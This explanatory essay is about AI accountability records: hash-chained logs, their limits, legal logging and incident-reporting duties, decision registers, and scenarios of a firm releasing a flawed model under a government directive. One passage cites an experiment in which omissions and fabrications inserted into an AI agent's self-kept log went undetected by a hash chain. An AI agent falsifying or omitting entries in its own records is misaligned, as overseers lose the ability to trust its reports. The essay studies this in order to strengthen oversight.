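The firm can deposit a hash without revealing the entry, which is useful when the entry is secret. But if an entry is short and predictable, an outsider could guess its wording and check the guess against the hash, so the firm should add a long string of random characters to the entry before calculating the hash. A hash cannot be used to restore an entry that someone has changed or deleted, so the outsider also needs a full copy, which the firm can encrypt.

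### What the log cannot prove

If the deposited hash matches, nobody has altered the recorded entries since the deposit. They may still be incomplete or false.

If the chief executive had telephoned the agency at 8:30 to ask for the order and nobody had recorded the call, the chain would still verify. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no analysis of the log alone can establish whether she made the call. A history with the call and a history without it could leave exactly the same entries. Any method that reads only the entries must return the same result for both, so the result is either wrong for one of them or inconclusive.

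Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an AI agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log outside the software detected all 28. The experiment concerned records of what software did, but conversations between executives and officials leave fewer automatic traces. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident system for AI agents and lists completeness as something the system does not try to provide.

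The remedy is to compare the log with a record that the firm does not write. Auditors do this when they ask a company's customers to confirm its sales. For the call at 8:30, an inquiry could use the agency's telephone records, which would show a call but not what anyone said. The agency's copy of an email would be better evidence because it includes the wording of the message.

False entries present a similar problem. If an entry falsely states that the firm warned the agency, the hash only shows that the entry has not changed since it was hashed. A receipt from the agency is much stronger evidence that the firm gave the warning.

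Zhao recommends deciding exactly what claim the records should settle, and what would count as proof, before anyone reads them. "We were open with the agency" is too vague to check. "Before the release, we told the agency about every serious flaw that our engineers had confirmed" is much better, because one confirmed serious flaw that the firm kept to itself would disprove it. Supporting the claim is harder, because an inquiry would need a complete list of the confirmed serious flaws and a receipt for each warning. If part of the list is missing, Zhao would treat the claim as undecidable and report the missing part as a separate failure. The gap would not justify assuming either that the firm hid a flaw or that it disclosed everything.

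### How records fail and what the remedies cost

The simplest way for an official to avoid a record is to give instructions orally. The firm can reply in writing the same day, describing what it understood the official to want and asking whether this was a request or an order. If the official does not answer, the unanswered message is evidence that the official had a chance to correct the firm's account, though it does not prove the account is accurate. But officials may speak less freely to a firm that writes everything down, and some may turn a request that the firm could have refused into an order.

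Secret directives are harder to deal with. A firm could leave the full record with an outside custodian who has a security clearance, such as a retired judge, so that a court or legislative committee could request it later. But the government usually decides who gets a clearance, so it could refuse one to a custodian it disliked. The firm could instead keep an encrypted record in its own building and deposit only the record's hash outside. This is cheaper, but if the firm destroys the record, nobody outside can read it. Either way, the firm must first check that the directive does not forbid the deposit.

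Legal privilege can hide a record from the people who need it. In the United States, it lets a firm withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, but a firm that copies a lawyer into every email about a directive may claim that the whole discussion is privileged. It is better to write a factual entry without legal opinions and a separate memo from the lawyers. The drawback for the firm is that the victims' lawyers can use the factual entry against it. If the firm argues in court that it relied on its lawyers' view of the directive, it will usually have to disclose their advice.

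People can delete evidence deliberately, but they also lose it by using messaging apps that erase conversations after a week. If a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a US federal judge may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable. This can help victims in court, but it doesn't recover the message. Automatically copying all messages with officials to an outside archive prevents most losses. Storage is cheap, but the archive would contain descriptions of unrepaired flaws, which would make it a target for attackers.

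Entries written after the event are less reliable because staff then know what they will need to justify. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns about objections logged only after the decision, because the record then suggests that someone heard the dissent when it could not have changed anything. If the firm deposits a hash of the record every evening, it cannot later insert an entry into an earlier day. Staff will make mistakes in hurried notes, though, and opposing lawyers can quote the visible corrections they have to add.

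Engineers who learn that objecting protects them may object to everything. A manager who receives forty routine warnings about a release may miss a serious one. The firm can require each formal objection to describe the flaw, the evidence and what would resolve it, and require a manager to answer in writing. It can also count how many decisions changed after an objection, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number. But an engineer with a good hunch and little evidence may then stay silent, so the firm also needs an informal way to raise doubts.

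Signing an objection can be risky for the engineer. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording how the public influences AI systems, allows people to sign under pseudonyms because signatures can expose them to coercion. But an inquiry can't question witnesses without knowing who they are, so someone outside the firm should hold the real names.

### What the law already requires developers to record

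Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as Zhao quotes it, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". This logging duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Wang (2026) adds in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that organisations using high-risk systems have their own duty to retain logs.

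Such logs could help show how the attacker got past the safeguard, but not who decided to release the model with the flaw, or on whose instruction. Article 12 also might not apply to the model in the release case, because a powerful general-purpose model is not automatically a high-risk system.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, dangerous loss of control and catastrophes, and a financial loss must exceed $1 billion to count as a catastrophe. The $100 million loss in the release case might therefore not be reportable.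 Even if it were, the law does not specifically require the firm to say whether an official had asked for the release.

SB 53's whistleblower rules may produce more useful evidence. They protect employees who assess or manage critical safety risks and who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update their directors about the reports it receives. A dated report from a safety engineer, followed by an update to the board, would make it hard for directors to claim ignorance. An engineer who reported a flaw they thought was serious but not catastrophic might have no protection under these rules.

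### Proposals for decision registers

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that comes much closer to a record of directives. Before making a consequential decision, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The developer would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full register, and the public would get a summary that names the person responsible and shows whether that person overrode a warning.

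The proposal has two advantages over ordinary incident reports. The developer must write most of the record before anyone knows the outcome, and reviewers judge how people made the decision rather than how it turned out. A chief executive who answered the safety team's warning in writing would have a defence even if an attack followed.

But the register has no specific place for instructions from outside the organisation. A developer could complete it correctly and name its chief executive as the decision maker without mentioning that an official had threatened her the day before. Adding entries for the directive and any contacts with officials would fix this fairly easily.

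The independent supervisor is a bigger problem because it does not exist yet. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to start publishing summaries alone and create the supervisor later by contract. Until then, nobody outside the developer would see the evidence behind its summary, and the developer would decide what to leave out. They also want secrecy to cover a record's contents but never its existence. A legislature could adopt that rule, but a developer can't adopt it alone if a lawful order forbids it to mention the directive.

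Naming one person may also encourage bad decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. When an official wants something, obeying is usually the easiest decision to defend. A register should therefore require reasons for obeying a directive as well as for overriding a safety warning.

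There is little evidence that the register would work. The case for it rests mostly on analogies with older institutions such as bank supervision and aviation. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. They also claim that the Nuremberg trials ended the defence of following orders, although the Rome Statute still allows it in narrow circumstances.

Two other proposals from 2026 focus on AI agents. Wang would give each important action by an agent a certificate showing who approved it and what evidence remains, and wants the organisation using the agent to have the final say. Blycha and colleagues would register agents and tie each one to a legally responsible person. They point out that current systems can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone had the legal authority to grant that permission. This distinction matters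 for directives too, because an email from a real government account may still contain an order that the sender had no power to give. But a certificate for an agent's actions would not record why a chief executive released the model. Blycha and colleagues also list testing among the work still to do.

### Three records of the same release

In each version of the release case below, the firm releases the model without the eight-week delay, and the attack follows.

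| What the record contains | Who must explain what | Moral judgement | The firm's legal defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written order, after a warning that the agency received and answered | The agency explains why it ordered the release, and the firm explains how it carried out the order | Little or no blame for the firm if the agency considered the warning properly | Strong, if the order was valid |
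| Nothing, although an official telephoned to request the release | The firm explains the release and the missing note, and the agency can deny the request | Probably high blame for the firm, but uncertain | None based on the request |
| A written order that the firm had lobbied for | The firm explains why it wanted the order, and the agency explains why it agreed | Depends mainly on whether the firm disclosed the flaw | Possible if it disclosed the flaw, very weak if it hid the flaw |

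In the first scenario, the firm sends the safety team's full report on Monday and receives an acknowledgement. On Wednesday the agency replies that its engineers have tested the flaw and expect monitoring to contain it. It cites a valid legal power and orders the firm to release this version of the system unrepaired. The acknowledgement helps the firm meet *Boyle*'s warning condition, and the reply is evidence that the agency made its own decision. An inquiry would still need the agency's test results to judge whether the agency made a competent effort. The firm also has to show that it ran the monitoring.

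If the firm had released the model on Tuesday, the times in the same documents would show that the order arrived too late to have caused the release.

In the second version, the chief executive remembers an official telling her to release the model, but the official remembers only asking how the launch was going. Phone records show a twelve-minute call, which fits either account. A note would have made it much harder for the official to avoid explaining the call, though it would not have given the firm a good legal defence.

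The missing note also leaves the moral question partly unanswered. If the official threatened to destroy the company, the chief executive may deserve much less blame than she appears to, even if nobody can prove the threat. An inquiry should say that it could not establish what happened during the call, and should not treat the lack of evidence as proof that nobody threatened her. If she admits that she never told the agency about the flaw, the inquiry can still blame her for that.

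The third version involves an invited directive. The order is the same as in the first version, but emails show that the chief executive asked for it a week earlier. That rules out coercion as an excuse, but the order may still justify the release if she sent the agency the full safety report. The contractor defence could also succeed, since none of *Boyle*'s three conditions depends on whether the supplier wanted the order. The victims would probably argue that the agency merely signed what the firm gave it, so a court would want to see whether officials tested the flaw or changed the draft. If she hid the flaw, she would deserve a great deal of blame, and the firm would fail the warning condition.

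If the firm's log began only when the order arrived, the first and third versions could produce the same entries, and every hash would verify. To tell them apart, an inquiry should ask both the agency and the firm for their messages from the weeks before the order.
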